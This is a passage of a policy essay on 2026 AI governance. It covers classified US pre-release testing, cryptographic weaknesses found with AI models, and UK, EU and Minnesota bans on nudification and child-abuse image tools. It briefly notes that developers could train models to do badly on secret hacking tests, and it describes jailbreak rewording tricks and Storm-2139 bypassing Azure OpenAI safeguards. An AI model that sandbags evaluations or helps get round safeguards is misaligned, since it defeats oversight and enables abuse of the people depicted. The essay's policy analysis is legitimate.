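American developers still decide when to release their models, at least formally. On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary process. The order told several agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

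A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. This period comes before even a limited release like Glasswing, and the order sets no separate waiting period before a public release. The order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could offset some of large organisations' advantage in vetting.

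The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise any compulsory licence, but it leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws. So ten days later, the Commerce Department was able to impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a 2018 law. Because the government can take a model off the market in an evening, developers have a strong incentive to join a voluntary process.

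Outsiders know little about how the process works. The administration finished the framework by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished in September. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order made the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

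Keeping the tests secret is sensible, because a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would interest attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. Hiding the procedure and the criteria for choosing partners is harder to justify. A company with early access to the best model can fix its products before its competitors do, so keeping the list of partners secret can distort the market, even if it also helps protect the country.

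The NSA may have more power in practice than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei names neither the models nor any source, so the report is hard to check. If it is true, the government has something close to a veto that no statute describes and that a developer would find hard to challenge.

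Two other developments in the autumn did little to clarify who is responsible. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it too is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said that officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Its independence matters because developers cite its judgments as outside confirmation that their safeguards work, as Anthropic did in June.

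### Weaknesses in cryptography

Developers sometimes have to hold back discoveries as well as abilities. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was fairly safe.

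Later discoveries were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

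The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards will probably wrongly flag more work by cryptographers, who test codes by trying to break them.

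On 2 December, before the joint statement, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The next day, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency.

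VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. According to this account, Google had reported similar but lesser progress. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

The joint statement does not mention any request to pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had made one. Two news organisations have reported the request, citing unnamed sources, so it probably has some basis, but its exact terms are unknown.

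Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, objects to slowing such research at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, especially when people need time to protect their systems. But cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser adds that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has an interest in the field's health, although most cryptographers would probably say much the same. The two AI companies, which also benefit from this argument, cite it in their statement.

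The argument against pausing the search for weaknesses is good. If OpenAI and Anthropic found theirs independently within months of each other, a third group could do the same, and defenders need to know which systems to replace first. The argument is less convincing against pausing the later step of turning a known weakness into a working attack, because defenders can start replacing a system once they know it is weak. A working attack would help them judge how urgent the replacement is, but it would also be worth stealing.

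Time matters more here than with ordinary software flaws, because a patch can't fix the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew of the problem before almost anyone else, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will surely take longer. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail the leading models in mathematics, but if the gap is about the same as in hacking, people outside the leading companies could have models that can find these weaknesses before most of the internet has switched.

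## Laws that ban AI systems built for harm

Developers hold back a few abilities of a general-purpose model so that people can keep using the rest. A system built for harm has no comparable uses to preserve, so a government can ban people from making or selling it at all. Such systems are hard to define because a nudification app and an ordinary photo editor may run on the same image model. Legislators have based their definitions on the maker's intention, the use the tool was adapted for, the judgment of a reasonable person, or the tool's foreseeable output.

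The new bans in Britain, the European Union and Minnesota all concern sexual images. Selling criminal chatbots still falls under offences written about 20 years ago for hacking tools.

### Hacking-tool offences

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that opened for signature in 2001, requires members to criminalise making, selling, importing or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or computer systems. The person must intend that someone use the program for such a crime. The article excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system, and countries can opt out of most of it.

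The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters thought an offence limited to tools designed exclusively for crime would be too hard to prove. They also rejected an offence covering any tool a criminal could use, which would have included much ordinary software. The wording they chose usually excludes dual-use tools.

Britain went further in 2006, when Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it for use in a computer crime, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

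The second test worried security professionals, because anyone who publishes a popular network scanner must expect some hackers to use it. Read literally, it could also cover a developer who publishes an open-weight model after finding that it can build complete attacks. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has many legitimate users and a legitimate market. These factors help the maker of an established product more than an unknown researcher with a new one.

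Germany had a similar argument over its own offence, and in 2009 its constitutional court reasoned that a program isn't illegal merely because it is suitable for crime. Someone must have developed or altered it with a criminal purpose, and there must be outward evidence of that purpose, such as the program's design or advertising. This is probably the best way to read laws on AI models too, since almost any capable model is suitable for some crime.

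### Whether these offences cover criminal chatbots

Intention is easy to prove against someone who advertises a chatbot for writing malware. It is harder to show that the seller supplied an "article". Section 3A extends that word to any program or data in electronic form, but the customer of a hosted chatbot receives only access to a service. Prosecutors could instead charge the seller with making or adapting the program, which sits on the seller's own server.

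There is some precedent for treating access to a service as an "article". In 2017 a court jailed Adam Mudd, who as a teenager had created and sold access to Titanium Stresser, a service that customers used to knock websites offline. One of the charges was supplying an article for computer misuse. Mudd pleaded guilty, so the court did not test whether access to a service counts as an article.

Article 6 doesn't apply to tools for fraud. It could cover a chatbot that writes phishing emails to steal passwords, because that helps with illegal access, but not one that writes fake investment offers. British prosecutors can instead use the Fraud Act 2006, under which making or supplying a tool for fraud carries up to ten years in prison. In Britain, the ability of a product like WormGPT to write scams could therefore bring a much longer sentence than its ability to write malware.

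Sellers who take buyers' money and deliver nothing, as FraudGPT's sellers apparently did, are hard to convict of supplying a hacking tool. They have committed fraud, but the buyers are unlikely to report it to the police.

The existing offences therefore cover most criminal chatbots, at least in Britain, and a new ban on them would add little. The bigger obstacle is finding sellers who use false names and take cryptocurrency. There is no well-known conviction for selling a criminal chatbot under these offences.

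### Models adapted to make child abuse images

In Britain, it was already illegal to make, possess or share AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not to possess a model specially trained to make them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May, explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced 128 named victims.

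The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence, section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, to fill that gap. It covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for creating child abuse images, or who possesses or supplies a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The word "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, which avoids the doubt about chatbots. The maximum sentence is five years.

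Possession matters here because a model file can be used to produce new images indefinitely. Someone who receives such a file without asking for it has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who possesses or supplies one also has a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Taking reasonable precautions is not a defence, presumably because nobody has a legitimate reason to sell such a model, even with precautions.

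According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", only offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. But the section contains no exemption for developers, so they have to rely on the words "made or adapted for use", which don't cover a general image model even if someone can misuse it. A model that a hobbyist has trained for adult pornography, and that also produces abuse images easily, is a harder case. A court would have to decide whether the hobbyist had adapted it for producing abuse images as well.

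In late July 2026, the official text still marked the section 46A offence as not in force, with no starting date, though ministers may have brought it into force since then. Until they do, someone in Britain can legally keep a model trained on a particular child's face, but any abuse image they make with it is a crime.

### Permission to test

A strict ban also affects people trying to make models safer. To find out whether a model can produce child abuse images, a tester has to ask it for some, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. If the tester first fine-tunes the model towards the harmful task, as in worst-case fine-tuning, the altered model could also count as "adapted" for abuse.

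Section 46A has defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company's safety team might argue that it is preventing crime, but few lawyers would want it to rely on that defence. The act therefore lets a minister authorise testing. According to the factsheet, the minister can permit "relevant organisations" to possess these models for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do.

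The factsheet describes permission to possess a model, but not to make one. If the regulations follow that description, an authorised charity could examine a model that offenders had altered, but a developer couldn't alter its own model in the same way without legal risk. That would rule out the most informative test of an open-weight model before release. Ministers could avoid this by making the permission cover fine-tuning under secure conditions.

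The EU's ban on AI systems that make child abuse material doesn't apply where national law recognises a defence for legitimate activity. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany an EU law, lists red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as a legitimate activity. Because the defence depends on national law, a laboratory may be able to run a test in one member state that would be legally risky in another.

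Testing for fake nudes of adults is easier because a tester can use a picture of a consenting volunteer or of a woman who doesn't exist, as the Tech Transparency Project did when it tested app-store tools.

### Britain's offence for nudification tools

Section 66I comes from another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who agree to the offence or knowingly let it happen are liable along with their company.

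Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, explains that a purported intimate image must look like a photograph or film of the person, appear to show an adult, and show them in an intimate state. A drawing doesn't qualify, and neither does a picture that appears to show a child. Section 66I therefore doesn't cover a model adapted only for pictures of children, which would have to be dealt with under section 46A.

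Prosecutors don't have to prove what the seller intended, because a person supplies a thing for this use if a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think so. Even if a site's disclaimer describes it as a fashion tool, a jury can consider its advertisements, its default settings and the buttons on its front page. The jury can also hear evidence that people use the product in other ways, which should protect ordinary photo-editing software.

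The test's result is harder to predict for a general chatbot that generates undressed images of people on request. When Grok did this in early 2026, a reasonable person might have said that xAI supplied a chatbot, not a generator of intimate images. After several days of publicity, with the feature still working, the same person might have answered differently, because "all the circumstances" presumably includes what a company knows and how long it waits to act.

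Consent is relevant only to the defence. A tool can be a generator of intimate images even if everyone in the pictures has agreed, so a company serving adult performers who edit their own photographs commits the offence unless it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Putting the burden of proof on the company is fair in one respect, because it knows how its own safeguards work.

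A tick-box is very unlikely to be enough. A company could instead ask the customer for a live video and compare it with the uploaded photograph. That would stop most people from making nude images of a classmate or colleague. It would not show that the person on camera was acting freely, since an abusive partner could be standing next to them. It would also require the company to collect videos of people's faces alongside their nude pictures, which could cause those people serious harm if anyone stole the files.

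Section 66I doesn't cover possession, so a customer who keeps a nudification program commits no offence under it. Holder notes, however, that other recent offences cover people who create fake intimate images or ask someone else to create them.

### The EU's two tests

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. It prohibits putting an AI system on the EU market, or into service, if the system makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child abuse material.

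A provider, the company that supplies the system, can break the ban in two ways. One is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. Under the AI Act, "intended purpose" depends largely on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If this were the only test, a provider that disguised a nudification app as a pet-portrait service might escape the ban.

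The other way applies, regardless of what the provider writes, if the system's design or abilities make the prohibited output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. This test covers both the disguised app and a general chatbot with weak filters. Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed it.

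### How good "adequate" safeguards have to be

The article doesn't define "adequate", but under a recital, safeguards qualify if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. That seems easier to satisfy than the article's requirement to "reliably prevent" it, and only the article is binding.

The difference matters for a large service. Suppose users send an image generator a million nudification requests a month and its filters stop 99.9% of them. The service still makes 1,000 abusive images a month. The provider could call this a sufficient reduction, but the women in the images could reasonably reply that the filters don't reliably prevent abuse.

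According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the ban began and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before the Commission can finalize the guidelines. Providers of general image services need this guidance, unlike those of obvious nudification apps.

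Guidelines that give a number, such as a maximum failure rate on a standard set of requests, would be easier to follow than a list of recommended techniques. But developers would train their filters on requests like those in the set, so testers would have to keep changing it.

### Liability for jailbreaks

The EU rule requires a provider to consider circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification, such as rewording a request or calling the picture a medical illustration. Once people report a trick that works, the provider has to take reasonable steps against it. The rule does not punish every jailbreak. No provider can stop them all, and a law that punished each one would drive general image tools off the market.

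This division seems fair. A provider isn't at fault just because someone finds a new way around its safeguards, but it may well be if that method still works a month later. The law also prohibits a deployer, an organisation or professional that uses the system, from deliberately bypassing the safeguards to make the banned material.

However, the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and that includes most customers of nudification tools. A teenager who uses one at home to make a fake nude of a classmate therefore doesn't break the EU ban, and such cases are left to national criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise making and then sharing such images, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

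### What happens to open-weight developers

The term "significant technical modification" is hard to apply to open-weight image models. If someone can produce nudes of real people by deleting a filter that runs alongside the model, that change takes a minute and is hardly significant. Fine-tuning the model takes more work, but hobbyists do it routinely, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

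If fine-tuning counts as significant, a developer only has to make sure that the released model doesn't easily produce the banned images. If it doesn't, the developer would also have to make the model resist fine-tuning, which nobody can yet do reliably. That would effectively ban many open-weight image models, and little in the text suggests that legislators wanted this. The recital says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. It also says that what a provider must do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example.

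Developers still have duties before release. The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse, but only the first has much chance of surviving once other people have the weights. Leaving nudes out of the training data doesn't stop a determined hobbyist, but it might count as a reasonable precaution. If the state of the art improves, a model that complied on its release date may look inadequate two years later. It is unclear what its developer should do then, since they can't update the downloaded copies.

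The ban also applies only to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is only a component of a system until someone adds something like a user interface. A small file that adapts Stable Diffusion to draw one particular woman may therefore fall outside the ban. A complete program that a hobbyist gives away may also fall outside it, because the Act's definition of putting something on the market requires a commercial activity, though a company that gives its product away is still covered. British law has neither gap, since electronic information counts as a "thing" and section 66I has no commercial requirement.

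### Face swaps and permitted uses

The EU ban has several limits meant to protect ordinary uses. It doesn't cover images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, images of people nobody could identify, or partly nude images that don't show intimate parts. Clothing try-on apps remain legal if they expose nothing or the person consents. Doctors can use a system that produces nude images for diagnosis or treatment, even when the patient is unconscious and can't consent.

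One exception in the amendment may be too broad. Editing doesn't count as "manipulation" if it neither increases the exposure of any intimate parts shown nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. The recital gives harmless examples, such as brightening a picture or changing the background. But the exception could also cover a tool that puts a politician's face on a performer in a pornographic video, because the swap changes whose body it appears to be without changing the exposure or the activity.

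A court would probably still apply the ban, on the grounds that the tool generates a new video of the politician engaged in sexual activity. Legislators clearly wanted this, since they meant to protect identifiable people. But the doubt matters because face-swapping sites are a large part of the market, and the final guidelines could remove it in a sentence. The British definition is safer because it covers an image that merely appears to be a photograph of the person.

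### Minnesota and free speech

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The state can fine a company $500,000 per violation. The law is civil, so violations don't carry prison sentences.

xAI sued shortly before the law took effect and asked a federal court to suspend it while the case proceeds. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused. As MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports, Frank wrote that the constitutional issues "are complex" and left them for later. He also criticised xAI for waiting so long to sue. A company that asks for an emergency order has to show that it can't wait, and a last-minute lawsuit makes that harder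 to believe.

The main dispute is over the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. xAI argues that the law restricts protected speech, and Minnesota replies that it is "narrowly tailored" to non-consensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). American courts often strike down laws that restrict the content of speech more than necessary.

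xAI's best argument is about the side effects. A company that faces $500,000 for each mistake may turn off lawful features as well, and xAI told the court that it would suspend some for users in Minnesota. A cartoonist who wants to mock a governor then loses a tool because of what other people do with it. Against this, a company can choose to withdraw more than the law requires, and doing so during a lawsuit helps its case. The state's position is stronger on the images themselves. A realistic fake nude of a private person adds nothing to public debate, and the person suffers even if the maker shows it to only a few friends.

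Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that Frank found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state. That finding concerns what should happen while the case is pending, and is weak evidence about who will win. Minnesota had also asked the court to dismiss the case when Frank ruled. Local radio station KDHL's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026) says xAI is appealing, but the other reports don't mention an appeal.

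EU legislators anticipated the same objection. They wrote that the ban is a justified limit on freedom of expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and because providers of general systems need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. A clear defence for providers with such safeguards would probably help Minnesota too, but news reports on its law don't mention one.

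### Three systems under four laws

The laws treat the simplest case alike and most others differently. The table applies them to a nudification app that asks customers to tick a consent box, a general image model that its developer hosts with filters, and an open-weight image model that someone other than its developer has fine-tuned to make nudes of real people. The third system has two rows because two people might be liable. The answers for section 46A assume it is in force.

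| System | UK section 46A | UK section 66I | EU ban | Minnesota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudification app with a tick-box | Only if someone made or adapted it for images of children | Yes, since a tick-box is hardly "all reasonable steps" | Yes, because of its intended purpose | Yes |
| Hosted general model with filters | No | Probably not, and good filters would support a defence | Only if the filters are inadequate | Possibly, if users get such images past the filters |
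| Open-weight model: the original developer | No | Probably not | Depends on whether fine-tuning is a significant modification | Unclear |
| Open-weight model: the person who fine-tuned it | Only if they adapted it for images of children | Yes, even if they give it away | Yes for a business that supplies a complete system, doubtful for a hobbyist's file | Yes if they run it as an app or website, unclear for a file |

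The two laws differ most on the hosted model. Liability under section 66I depends mainly on what the company supplied the model for, so a real general-purpose product is fairly safe from liability even if its filters are mediocre. Under the EU ban, liability depends on the quality of the filters. This gives a developer a stronger reason to improve them, but the developer can't be sure it is complying until someone explains what "adequate" means.

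The British law is stricter on the fine-tuned model. It applies to the person who adapted the model for harm, whether or not they earn money, and mostly doesn't apply to the original developer. The EU law was written for product safety, so it works best against companies with customers. It may not cover an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a file, even though they could supply hundreds of other people.

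Combining the British and EU tests would work better than using either alone. The British test suits people who build or adapt a tool for abuse, while the EU's suits companies whose general products make abuse easy. A country that adopted both would still have to say clearly that a developer isn't responsible for fine-tuning it could not reasonably have prevented.

### Penalties that sound larger than they are

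EU fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two, and most nudification sellers are presumably small.

A seller with €2 million in annual sales would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. Even if one small company earned all of the $36 million a year that Lakatos gave as an upper estimate for the nudification business, its maximum fine would be about $2.5 million. Such a seller might treat the fine as a business expense, although an order to stop selling in Europe would hurt more. Minnesota's $500,000 penalty for a single violation is a much larger threat to a small company, as is a British prison sentence for the person who runs it.

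The size of the fine matters more for a company like xAI, which has property and customers in Europe and can't avoid the fine by changing its name. The same is true of any large developer whose filters are inadequate. The EU ban may therefore do more to improve general-purpose products than to close the specialist sites that prompted it.

### Sellers abroad, and enforcement so far

All these laws are hard to enforce against a seller in another country. Section 66I can apply to British nationals and British companies that commit the offence abroad, so a London business can't avoid it by moving its website to a foreign subsidiary. It doesn't extend in the same way to a foreign company that runs a site from its own country. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in Europe, but a regulator still has to identify the owner and collect the fine.

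The EU also divides responsibility between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Grok fits both descriptions. A small nudification site running on someone else's open-weight model usually falls to national authorities, which differ in staff and expertise. They therefore have to deal with most of the anonymous operators, who are harder to find than the companies the AI Office supervises.

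Reports and official pages on the new laws mention no conviction under section 66I, no fine under the EU ban and no penalty under the Minnesota law. There may still have been some, particularly in Britain, where an investigation can go on for months before it becomes public. The Home Office published its police guidance on the section 66I offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

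The first sign from Europe is discouraging. On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the sites' operators had known the date since July and had apparently not tried to block European visitors. Some may expect that nobody will find them. The Commission has started with companies it can find, and Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that it is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about their part in distributing the apps.

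## Limiting supply through hosts, sellers and export rules

A nudification seller who hides from regulators still depends on companies that operate openly. The seller typically downloads an adapted version of someone else's image model from a model-sharing site and rents computers to run it. Customers find the seller through an app store or an advertisement and pay by card. Any of these companies can refuse to take part without waiting for a conviction. Someone who wanted to make a virus would also need physical material, such as DNA made to order.

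| Company | What it can do | What it can't reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the original model | Filter the training data, or close accounts on a hosted model | Copies of weights it has published |
| Model-sharing site | Remove adapted models | Files that people have already downloaded |
| Cloud provider | Check who its customers are and close accounts | Home computers |
| App store | Reject or remove an app, or hide it from searches | Websites, and apps already on people's phones |
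| Payment processor | Refuse to handle a seller's payments | Cryptocurrency |
| DNA supplier | Refuse an order | Orders to suppliers that don't check |

### Model-sharing sites

Much of the trade on these sites is in LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that teach an image model to draw something new, such as a particular woman's face. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* describes a study of user requests on Civitai, a large model-sharing site. More than half were for sexually explicit content, and 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved LoRAs.

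In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save the files and re-uploaded them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that July.

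The Oxford Internet Institute's study *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had counted nearly 35,000 such models, which suggests that most were not moved. But the two counts may not cover the same sites, and nobody knows how many people kept private copies. Civitai would probably have done better to remove the files without notice. Hosts could also share digital fingerprints of removed files so that other sites can recognise them, though even a trivial change to a file prevents an exact match.

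Similarly, people had already copied DeepNude and GPT-4chan before GitHub and Hugging Face acted. Removal mostly stops people who would not know where else to look. That group is probably large, but no one has measured it.

### Payment firms

Civitai introduced its ban in the same month it lost its card processor. From 23 May, users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for "Buzz", the currency they spend on generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic models and depictions of real celebrities, and it too blamed payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Two of the largest sites therefore changed their rules within about two months, faster than any of the new laws has worked.

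The pressure also led Tensor.Art to restrict pornography in general, most of which is legal. Users who lose access to legal material this way have no court to appeal to.

State attorneys general have tried to put the same pressure on nudification sellers. In August 2025, 47 of them sent letters to firms including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Google (National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms*, 2025). They asked payment firms to drop any seller they learned was connected to deepfake pornography tools, and search engines to limit searches for such tools (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Urges Tech Companies to Stop the Spread of Deepfake*).

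Months later, many nudification sites were still accepting card payments by routing them through cryptocurrency firms. Losing its card processor is a serious threat to Civitai because it has investors and lawful customers, but a site that sells only fake nudes can change its name and find another way to get paid.

### App stores

Apple and Google already ban nudification apps, so the problem is enforcement. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Google removed 31. Business Today's *Apple, Google pull nudify apps after probe* (2026) puts the apps' lifetime revenue at about $117 million. The stores take up to 30% of such sales, so they may have earned as much as $35 million.

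According to the Campaign for Accountability, the investigators looked again in April and found that the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions were leading people to these apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven (IBTimes UK, *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*). Apple removed several more in July after legal action (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). In October the investigators found 135 apps. The trade had clearly continued, but the higher number doesn't prove that it had grown, because they had used twice as many search terms as in April.

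Age limits don't help much because both stores rely on developers to describe their own apps. The Tech Transparency Project also found that apps kept working on its test phones after the stores removed them.

Some sellers get past the stores' reviewers by showing them a different app. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's explanation that a newly installed app contacts the seller's server, which selects the innocent or the explicit version. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seems to be one trigger for the explicit version, so a reviewer who installs the app directly sees a language tutor or a fitness coach.

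Apple tightened its rules against this trick in October. But Tsai, a software developer, says the apps already broke the old rules and that Apple's review process can't catch an app that changes after approval.

The research group AI Forensics traced 444 apps to one network of this kind. In the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, 林 (2026) says that 27 were still in Google's store on 11 September and 21 in Apple's. The network had been publishing apps for about a year. At a steady pace, it would have added eight or nine a week, so with 48 online at once, each would have lasted between five and six weeks. This estimate is rough, because the network published dozens in some weeks, but it suggests that how quickly stores remove apps matters more than how their rules are worded. If the stores removed each app within a week, only about nine would be online at a time.

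The advertisements are probably the best place for an app store to look for these apps, since it could follow them as a customer would. AI Forensics found over 84,000 advertisements that fitted the network's pattern. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Apple removed 19 apps, but only after journalists had sent it the web domains involved.

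### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Hosted models are easier to defend, because a reseller needs a working account. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Storm-2139 was misusing its Azure OpenAI service, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. The group had collected login credentials that customers had accidentally made public. It used them to enter the customers' accounts, altered the service to get around its safeguards and resold access.

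Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles in the network. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them, including many sexual pictures of celebrities.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. A civil case let Microsoft act before it knew who they were, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame each other. By late February Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to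 avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

This is good evidence that a lawsuit can expose and disrupt a group. Microsoft also says it cut off the group's income, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. The wider trade continued. SecurityWeek reported in early 2026 on a newer operation that scans the internet for exposed AI systems, tests each one within two to eight hours, and sells access to more than 30 models.

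Convictions can follow a seizure, but they can take more than a year. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 web domains from a group that sold phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sent members of the group to prison (Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*).

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Cloud companies could ask for proof of identity before they rent out computers or models, as banks do before they open accounts. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring this for foreign customers of American providers.

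The closest thing to a test is the 2023 seizure of infrastructure belonging to Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold tools for beating identity checks. Microsoft says the seizure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, which suggests that a few wholesalers supply most of the fake accounts. The result is weaker evidence for stricter checks, because the reduction came from closing down a wholesaler.

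Criminals can also avoid the checks by using other people's accounts, as Storm-2139 did. Willison (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of resellers, mostly in China, who sell cheap access to language models. The resellers get this access by abusing free trials, sending requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, or paying with stolen cards. Providers therefore also have to watch for strange use after sign-up. Identity checks also keep out honest people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, and they don't stop a seller with a good graphics card from running an image model at home.

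### Licences that forbid harmful uses

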